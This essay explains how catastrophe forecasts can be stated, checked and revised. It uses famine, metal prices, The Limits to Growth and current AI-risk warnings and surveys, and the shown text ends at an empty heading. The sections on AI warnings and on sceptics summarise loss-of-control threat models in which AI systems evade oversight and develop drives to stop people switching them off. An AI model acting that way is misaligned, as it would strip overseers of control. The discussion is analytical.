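# How Expert Communities Revise Catastrophe Forecasts, and What Warnings About AI Can Learn

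## Warnings, forecasts and what can become of them

A catastrophe forecast is a statement by people with relevant expertise that a very harmful event may happen. It may include a probability and a date, or neither. Scientists and engineers have issued such forecasts about famine, the ozone layer, nuclear winter, the year-2000 computer bug, epidemics, asteroid impacts and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the older warnings proved right and some wrong, and experts revised several as the evidence changed. A few are hard to judge because people acted on them and the disaster then did not happen.

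### Forecasts, conditions and scenarios

Take a town behind a dike. In autumn a hydrologist studies the river and concludes that if the council leaves the dike as it is, the river has a 30% chance of flooding the town next spring. If the council raises the dike by a metre, the chance is 2%. Both are conditional forecasts: statements of what will happen if a named action is or is not taken. An unconditional forecast is a statement of what will happen with people's reactions to the forecast included, so to make one the hydrologist must also guess what the council will do. If she thinks there are three chances in four that it will raise the dike, her unconditional forecast is

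0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9%.

All three numbers can be right together. One reporter may print 30% and another 9%, and both may be quoting her correctly.

Raising the dike is mitigation, which means action that makes a harm less likely or less severe. If the council raises it because of her forecast and this keeps the town dry, the forecast was a self-defeating prophecy, one that prevents the event it predicts by changing how people behave. A self-fulfilling prophecy changes behaviour in a way that brings the event about, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads its depositors to rush to withdraw their money.

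A scenario is a detailed possible course of events. For the council's emergency drill, the hydrologist might describe a March night when warm rain falls on deep snow, a pump fails at two in the morning and water overflows near the school. Events are very unlikely to unfold exactly this way, since each added detail can only lower the probability. This may not even be the most likely way for the town to flood. Readers still mistake scenarios for forecasts, especially when the title includes a year, as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of runaway AI progress.

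### Probabilities and dates

A hydrologist who gives a town a 30% chance of flooding in spring can't be proved wrong by a single year. If the town stays dry, the outcome she considered more likely has happened. Over many forecasts, people can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives fifty events a 20% chance each, about ten of them will happen. A few decades of records are enough to check flood forecasts, but no such record can exist for human extinction, so anyone judging the calibration of someone who forecasts it has to rely on that person's answers to other questions.

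Dates bring a further trap. Suppose the council asks an engineer when an ageing sluice gate will fail, and she answers with a distribution:

| Year | Chance that the gate fails in this period | Chance that it has failed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 10% | 36% |
| 2030 | 6% | 42% |
| 2031 | 5% | 47% |
| 2032 | 4% | 51% |
| 2033–2045 | 29% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

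The mode, the single most likely year for the gate to fail, is 2028. The median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having failed, falls in 2032. The median is later because the gate could fail decades after 2028 but at most a year or two before it. If the engineer tells the council "most likely 2028" and the gate holds, people will say in January 2029 that she got it wrong, even though she had given a 74% chance that the gate would last through 2028.

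### The fates of a warning

After a hydrologist warns a town that it will flood within a certain period, the flood may come as she forecast. It may also not come, either because the council raised the dike or because the river was never going to reach the town. Or she may be right about the danger but wrong about its timing or size, so that the water arrives five years late or fills only the cellars. The forecast remains unresolved until the period she named is over.

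A false alarm is a warning of an event that would not have happened even without mitigation. Even good forecasters raise them. If nobody reinforces a dike, a perfectly calibrated hydrologist who warns every year of a 30% chance of flooding will raise false alarms in about seven years out of ten. A missed disaster is a harmful event that experts failed to warn of or said was unlikely.

The hard case is the dry spring after the council has raised the dike. Did the dike save the town, or was there nothing to save it from? Imagine a resident who gives even odds to two views: that the river is as dangerous as the hydrologist said, and that it could never reach the town. If the river is dangerous, a dry spring behind the raised dike has a probability of 98%. If it is harmless, the probability is 100%. So after a dry spring the resident's belief in the danger should be

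(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1.00) = 49.5%.

The probability has hardly moved from 50%. If the council had left the dike alone, the same dry spring would have lowered it to 41%. We learn less about the danger from an uneventful outcome when the mitigation is more effective.

To learn more, the resident needs evidence about the counterfactual, or what would have happened if people had acted differently. If the high-water mark is above the old crest of the dike and below the new one, the extra metre kept the water out. If the mark is far below the old crest, this spring's warning was a false alarm. Most people do not look for the mark, so they fall into the preparedness paradox, the tendency to think a danger was small because preparation kept the damage small. The year-2000 bug and the ozone layer raise the same problem on a global scale, where there is no single mark to check.

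### The warnings about AI

The best-known warning about AI is a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by then. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19,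 and argued that institutions for AI should be in place before the danger arrives.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted it to be common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Because it is so short, the sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so no event could count as evidence against it.

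*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could lead to human extinction. Governments launched this series of reports after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. The report treats extinction as the most severe outcome of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need both capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them that way. People would also have to deploy the systems in settings that gave them the access to do harm.

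Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at a sufficient level. That judgement is a year old, and they noted that the length of task an AI agent can handle alone had doubled about every seven months. They put no probability on loss of control. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, put it more bluntly in July 2026, warning that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late for governments to use it.

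*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, scores existing experiments on how well they measure the properties that loss of control would require. The reviewers found only weak support for the plausibility of loss of control. They attribute this to the immaturity of the tests and deny that it shows the risk is low. Their reasoning is sound, because a poor test can find little even when the risk is high.

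### How probable experts think a catastrophe is

The newest probabilities come from a standing panel of 339 experts, described by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They set it up to replace bold claims with forecasts that can be proved wrong. In May and June 2026 the organisers asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people) within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the answers depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

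These forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, which is a state of the world and not an action that anyone takes, so they are not quite like the dike forecast. The gap between 2% and 10% is therefore not an estimate of what a law to slow AI down would achieve. In their written reasons, some panel members doubted that the death toll would reach 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, so their forecasts already took people's reactions into account. The median expert does expect a smaller disaster, giving a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, give 70%, and the general public gives 35%.

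*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports numbers that look far more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their estimates. Assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities". When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%.

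Expert estimates of 21.5% within five years and 1% by 2030 can mostly be reconciled. Saeri and colleagues, who report the higher figure, define a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or comparable harm to things like democracy. They also report means, which a few high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

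Individual experts' estimates vary much more widely and are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That month Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", without giving a number (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated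 slowdown. Either of those would leave his forecast untested.

Older estimates still circulate as though they were current. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, as the survey's organisers point out in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the result doesn't seem to come from worried people being more likely to respond. Bengio's own estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome dates from the same period. *An International Agreement to Prevent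 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes it next to a range of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy preference does not translate into a probability of catastrophe, since someone who puts the risk at 2% may well want to slow down.

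All the dated forecasts here are still unresolved. Williams's three-year forecast runs to 2029, the Delphi study's five-year forecast to late 2030, and Hubinger's ten-year forecast to 2036.

### Those who think the warnings misplaced

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) starts with these two estimates and examines why experts disagree. His 111 respondents, mostly academics, fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and believes that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which would lead them to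 try to prevent people from switching them off.

The clusters are less distinct than they sound. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Much of the scepticism is evidently about how large the danger is.

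Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the concepts of AI safety. Better explanation might help, as he suggests, but it is just as likely that people who already worry about AI read about it more. Only one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

Klainerman, a mathematician, objects more narrowly to the idea that AI will soon improve itself without limit. He argues that particular achievements do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues record two broader objections, that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities needed for loss of control and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If the first is right, there is no danger to avert. The second is itself a forecast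 about mitigation, and someone who relies on it can still agree with the people who signed the 2023 statement about what unmonitored systems might do.

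## How to state a warning so that it can be checked

The hydrologist can give the council a warning that people can check, unlike the 2023 statement on AI. Suppose she says, "If you leave the dike as it is, there is a 30% chance that river water will reach the town hall steps by 31 May. If less than 20 centimetres of snow lies in the hills on 1 March, I will lower that to 10%." Her warning contains an event, a date, a probability, an assumption and an observation that would lower the estimate.

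The event should be something that people who disagree about the danger would still agree had happened. Water reaching the town hall steps meets this test better than "serious flooding", which people may judge by whether their own cellars flooded. People who forecast AI often don't specify the event. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that "timelines" can refer to, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. Two people who both answer "2027" may therefore be predicting different events.

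The date in a warning is the last day on which the event would count as confirming it. Without a date, a forecaster whose predicted disaster hasn't happened can always say it is still coming.

A warning should give its probability as a number, since words hide more disagreement than people expect. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

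A forecast's assumptions are the conditions the forecaster takes as fixed. Suppose a hydrologist forecasts a 30% chance of a flood this spring, assuming the dike stays at its current height. If the council raises the dike, the forecast no longer applies, and a spring without a flood does not count against it. The hydrologist has to state her assumptions beforehand, because anyone can excuse a failed forecast by adding an assumption afterwards.

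The snow measurement gives the council something to check in March, long before the deadline. If the hills are bare and the hydrologist still says 30%, she must explain why to the council.

### Famine in the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with a forecast that had more of these parts than most: an event, a decade and something close to certainty, with no conditions. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone started at that point. *The Real Population Bomb*, a critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, also quotes his claim that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate".

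Later in the book he was less sure. American Vision, a Christian group hostile to his views, quotes a passage from the first edition in which he called the future food supply "open to debate". He wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists, but did not say how strongly. The book contains both a flat prediction and a hedged one, and readers can quote whichever suits them.

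Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere. The world death rate fell from about 12 per 1,000 people a year in 1970 to about 10 in the early 1980s. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, food production per person rose by more than a quarter in the forty years after the book appeared, and none of the famines happened because world food production fell behind population. The institute has an interest in saying so, but no count of famine deaths comes near hundreds of millions.

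In an interview with Publishers Weekly forty years after the book, Ehrlich explained that the green revolution (the spread of high-yield wheat and rice, with the fertiliser and irrigation they need) had succeeded beyond expectation. That is a fair account of his mistake, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because he had said that no programme would be enough. In 2004 he conceded that starvation had been less extensive than he expected and pointed to some 600 million people who were still very hungry. That number is terrible, but it measures hunger rather than the starvation he had forecast.

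In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich argued that critics had mistaken the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* for predictions, although the text said they were not. They were right about the scenarios, but the book's opening lines were not part of one. Tasmanian Times' *Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb Argument Was Right 4* argues that fossil fuels made farming far more productive than Ehrlich had foreseen, and that the bomb will "inevitably detonate" once those fuels become too scarce and expensive. This defence gives no date, so it cannot be shown to be wrong. Some defenders add that famine warnings helped to avert famine, which would make the book partly a self-defeating prophecy.

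Ehrlich's forecast most lacked a stated observation that would change his mind early. India, whose prospects he thought hopeless, harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and about 20 million in 1970. If he had written in 1968 that a rise of that size would halve his estimate, he could have revised it within two years and kept most of his credibility.

### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon believed that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, so raw materials become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on it, and Ehrlich accepted with the physicists John Holdren and John Harte. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the basket cost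 more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88 even before adjusting for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost more than half its value.

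The bet was well drafted, since anyone with a price list could settle it. Its weakness is that the outcome was only loosely tied to the beliefs behind it. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, and they depend on recessions and cartels as well as on scarcity. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international body that had been propping it up ran out of money.

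In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran Ehrlich and Simon's bet with other starting years going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost. Pooley and Tupy later measured the price of the same metals in the hours of work needed to buy them, and on that basis Simon would usually have won. Hourly pay has tended to rise faster than other prices, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of unit.

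The result of a single decade is weak evidence. If someone thinks it equally likely that Simon's side wins six decades in ten or four in ten, his victory in 1990 should raise their probability for the first view from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet in 1995, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and the amount of rice and wheat grown per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of the running track when his prediction was about the athletes. The complaint has some force, but it applies equally to the first bet, since the price of tungsten doesn't directly measure human welfare either.

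### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a warning about resources that readers have argued over ever since. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. They ran it to the year 2100 under different assumptions. In the "standard run", in which people go on behaving as before, growth ends and population and industry collapse during the 21st century. In some other runs, people limit births and investment early enough to avoid collapse.

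The team presented the runs as scenarios and left the numbers off the vertical axes because they trusted the shapes of the curves more than the values. But they also made a conditional forecast that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the "most probable" result would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. Readers who thought the book predicted a collapse had therefore not misread it badly.

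The dates that critics took from it are another matter. The book has a table showing how long known reserves of various resources would last. Suppose the reserves equal *s* years of use at today's rate, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year. Total use over *t* years is then (e^(rt) − 1)/r times this year's use. Setting that equal to *s* gives

t = ln(1 + rs) / r.

For oil the team took s = 31 years and r = 3.9%, which gives 20 years. This figure assumes that no oil will be available beyond known reserves, which include only what companies have already found and can extract at a profit. Companies keep looking for more. Critics such as the journalist Ronald Bailey left out the assumption and turned the figure into a prediction that oil would run out by 1992. Another column in the same table assumes five times the known reserves and gives 50 years for oil. The team's point was that five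 times as much oil would last only two and a half times as long if consumption kept growing.

Graham Turner's *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 lay closer to the standard run than to runs with sweeping technological fixes or a stabilised world. Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison, which used a later version of World3 and two more decades of data, found that two runs fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse driven by pollution, while the other assumes very fast technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Nebel, Kling, Willamowski and Schell (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data and again got growth followed by collapse, with the peaks a few years later than in the original.

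None of this tests the warning itself, because the runs rise together for decades and separate only around the present. Data from the rise can hardly distinguish them, and a model of continued growth without collapse could have matched much of the same data. The recalibrated version matches the past partly because Nebel and colleagues fitted it to past data, and they cautioned that the relationships in the model may not hold once a decline begins. The test is whether industrial output and food production start to fall over the coming years, and by how much.

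### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. This is a forecast of capability rather than catastrophe, but the expert panel considered a catastrophe much more likely if AI progresses quickly.

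The probability is unclear because Anthropic's wording varies. In its formal submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the same document, it made the stronger claim that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Elsewhere on its website, Anthropic expects systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many fields", and gives the date only as "the next few years".

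Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at most research companies, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at 6%.

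The missing probability affects how much anyone can learn from the result. An observer might start out trusting Anthropic and Greenblatt equally. If powerful AI fails to arrive and Anthropic's "could" meant 50%, the observer's trust in Greenblatt should rise to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50) = 65%. If "could" meant 25%, it should rise only to 56%. If powerful AI does arrive and "could" meant 50%, the observer's trust in Anthropic should rise to 89%.

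Greenblatt did not want to wait until July 2027, so he worked out what people should see before then if progress was fairly smooth. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) to about 60% of its length. *AI 2027* is named after its writers' most likely year, not their median.

| Date | What Greenblatt would expect if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
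| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |

He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March. He also said in advance that he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15% if the June row came true.

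Greenblatt's choice of measure improved on an earlier one, the share of code written by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but not uniformly. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt put the company's average nearer 50% of the lines that engineers merged into its software. Amodei had not specified whose code counted, or whether throwaway scripts did. Even an agreed figure would have meant little, because Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably writing most of the code they kept.

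Claims about speed-ups also need a clear definition. After Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made staff far more productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed what "4x" would mean. One possible definition is that the company would be equally happy with the AI or with technical staff who worked four times as fast without it.

As of early December 2026 the prediction has neither come true nor failed, but AI has progressed much faster than Greenblatt expected. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) attributes a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself. Greenblatt had guessed in 2025 that making engineers ten times as fast would make AI progress only about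 1.7 times as fast. If that guess is right, engineers are now working about ten times as fast, twice the September checkpoint.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure by a different calculation. Doubling overall progress requires software ideas to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes and has not sped up. If experiments need labour and computing power in equal measure, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra's figure covers all research work, not only engineering, and both calculations start from METR's estimate, which METR thought could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The calculations are rough, but only a large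 error would bring the answer down to the 1.75 that Greenblatt expected for this month.

Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether AI now does virtually all research engineering, as the December row requires. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, though they could still publish their main conclusions. A forecast about what happens inside a company needs a judge with access, and here Anthropic, which made the forecast, controls how much of the judge's evidence the public can see.

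Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. So the prediction may well miss its July deadline, but 6% now looks far too low. Greenblatt had begun revising his forecast long before METR reported. In early 2026 he nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He could identify the exact number he had got wrong because he had written it down.

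### One warning rewritten

Many current warnings have fewer parts than Anthropic's prediction. Amodei argued in September that gaining "an extra year or two" before AI reaches "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). This has the form of a conditional forecast, but two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether AI had reached a critical level.

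Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns more vaguely that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The illustrative version below uses Greenblatt's test for full automation, which is that removing people would slow progress by about 5%. All its other figures are invented.

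> If no law or agreement between companies limits the training of AI, there is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2028 at least one company could stop all human work on its AI research and slow that research by no more than 5%. An outside evaluator with full access will decide whether a company has reached this point, after a month's trial in which AI does the research alone. If the evaluator finds on 31 December 2027 that people still choose most of the experiments at every leading company, we will lower the estimate to 11%.

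The part about institutions needs a test of its own, such as how many governments have the legal power to halt a training run. The 11% comes from two further guesses. If full automation is going to arrive by the end of 2028, the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that people will still be choosing most experiments a year earlier. If it is not, the chance is 70%. The revised estimate is then

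(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 11%.

If the evaluator instead finds a company where AI already chooses most of the experiments, the same guesses raise the estimate to 53%.

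## How to forecast a disaster that the forecast may prevent

The rewritten warning about automated AI research opens with "If no law or agreement" because its readers could pass such a law. An astronomer forecasting an eclipse can ignore how readers will react because they can't affect the eclipse, but someone forecasting an epidemic has to consider their reactions, which matter more as more people believe the forecast.

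### How a forecast changes its own outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, using a 1932 run on a sound bank as his main example. He called the opposite, a prediction that stops itself from coming true, a suicidal prophecy. In an earlier paper he had suggested that Marx made one by predicting that workers would become ever poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, and it encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the decline.

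In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck discussed a plainer case, in which an agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and use their land for something else, so the glut never happens and the price may even rise. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) sets out Buck's four conditions for such a case: the truth of the prediction must depend on whether the forecaster makes it public, people must get the relevant beliefs from its publication, they must act on those beliefs, and something about the publication or its effects must be abnormal or unexpected. The last condition would exclude many warnings about disasters, since a health agency that publishes a frightening figure usually hopes for the reaction it gets.

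Harel objects to the first condition because nobody can observe what would have happened if the economist had kept quiet. He instead compares two periods, and calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions of some quantity came true before people believed them and failed afterwards because people believed them and reacted. An economist can check this for wheat prices because he can forecast them privately for years before he publishes. The test can't be applied to a disaster that has never happened, because there is no earlier run of correct forecasts.

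*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) gives the most useful definition of a reflexive prediction for warnings that come with probabilities. It requires only that publishing the prediction changes the probability of the event. The paper also shows that publication affects what anyone can learn from the outcome. Suppose three voters will each toss a coin to choose between two candidates. An analyst believes the first voter will choose candidate X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction to herself, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if she is right about that voter and a 1/4 chance if she is wrong, so a win is three times as likely if she is right. If she announces it and persuades the second voter to back X, the chances become 1 and 1/2, and a win is only twice as likely if she is right. Other reactions can raise this ratio to four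 or push it below one. If it is below one, a win for X is evidence that she was wrong about the first voter.

### When a single number can still be right

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that in a large class of cases a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts could not be correct, because businesses would react to the forecast and make it false, then react to the corrected forecast and make that false too, without end.

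*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Let R(p) be the true probability of an event after a forecaster has announced the probability p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. On a square graph with p on the horizontal axis and R(p) on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. If R has no jumps, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right and must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one public forecast is correct.

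Suppose an epidemiologist forecasts whether a new virus will overwhelm a country's hospitals this winter. The higher the probability she announces, the more careful people become, and the true probability is

R(p) = 0.4 − 0.3p.

The forecast is correct when p = 0.4 − 0.3p, which gives p = 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31%. If she first announces 40%, the true figure falls to 28%. If she then corrects her forecast to 28%, people relax a little and the true figure rises to 31.6%. Morgenstern's chain of corrections never ends here, but each error is 30% as large as the one before, so she soon gets close enough.

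She would have more trouble if people reacted more strongly. With R(p) = 0.9 − 1.5p, a forecast of 36% is correct, but if she starts at 40% and keeps correcting, she announces 30%, then 45%, then 22.5%, moving further from 36% each time. To find the correct forecast, she has to know in advance how people will react. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that anyone able to predict an event privately would also know this, which is a strong assumption when the event is an unprecedented disaster.

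Now suppose that the government reacts to her forecast but the public doesn't. If she announces 20% or less, the government does nothing and the risk is 40%. If she announces more than 20%, it acts and the risk falls to 5%. No number she announces can match the resulting risk, because R jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 20%.

Harel calls a reaction weak if it is predictable and nobody is trying to prove the forecaster wrong, as with this government. He argues that jumps are common even in weak reactions. For example, many shoppers will pay $39.99 for something but not $40. When a reaction jumps, a correct forecast may still exist, but it is no longer guaranteed.

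Harel calls a reaction strong if nobody could have predicted it. For example, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer then invents one that can. Harel concludes that correct forecasts are impossible in such cases, but this is too pessimistic about forecasts stated as probabilities. The physicist can't foresee the invention, but she can allow a 3% chance that somebody will find a way to stop the asteroid, and she can be well calibrated over many such judgements.

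Harel calls a reaction to a forecast vicious if it aims to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared such reactions to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and they thought them unimportant in practice. Harel suggests that wheat growers might produce less than a government economist forecast, to discredit him and get a higher controlled price. He admits that such schemes would be hard to verify. Vicious reactions seem less of a worry for warnings about disasters, because a company that wants to discredit a warning about its product can do so by preventing the disaster, which is what the forecaster wanted.

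There is a mathematical way round the jump. If the epidemiologist announces 20% in three winters out of seven and 21% in the other four, choosing at random, the average risk is

3/7 × 40% + 4/7 × 5% = 20%,

which is close to her average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises and sees enough cases can always achieve this kind of match, however abruptly people react. He also shows that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in what happens. Here they would leave the country unprotected in three winters out of seven for the sake of the forecaster's record.

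### Forecasts with an "if"

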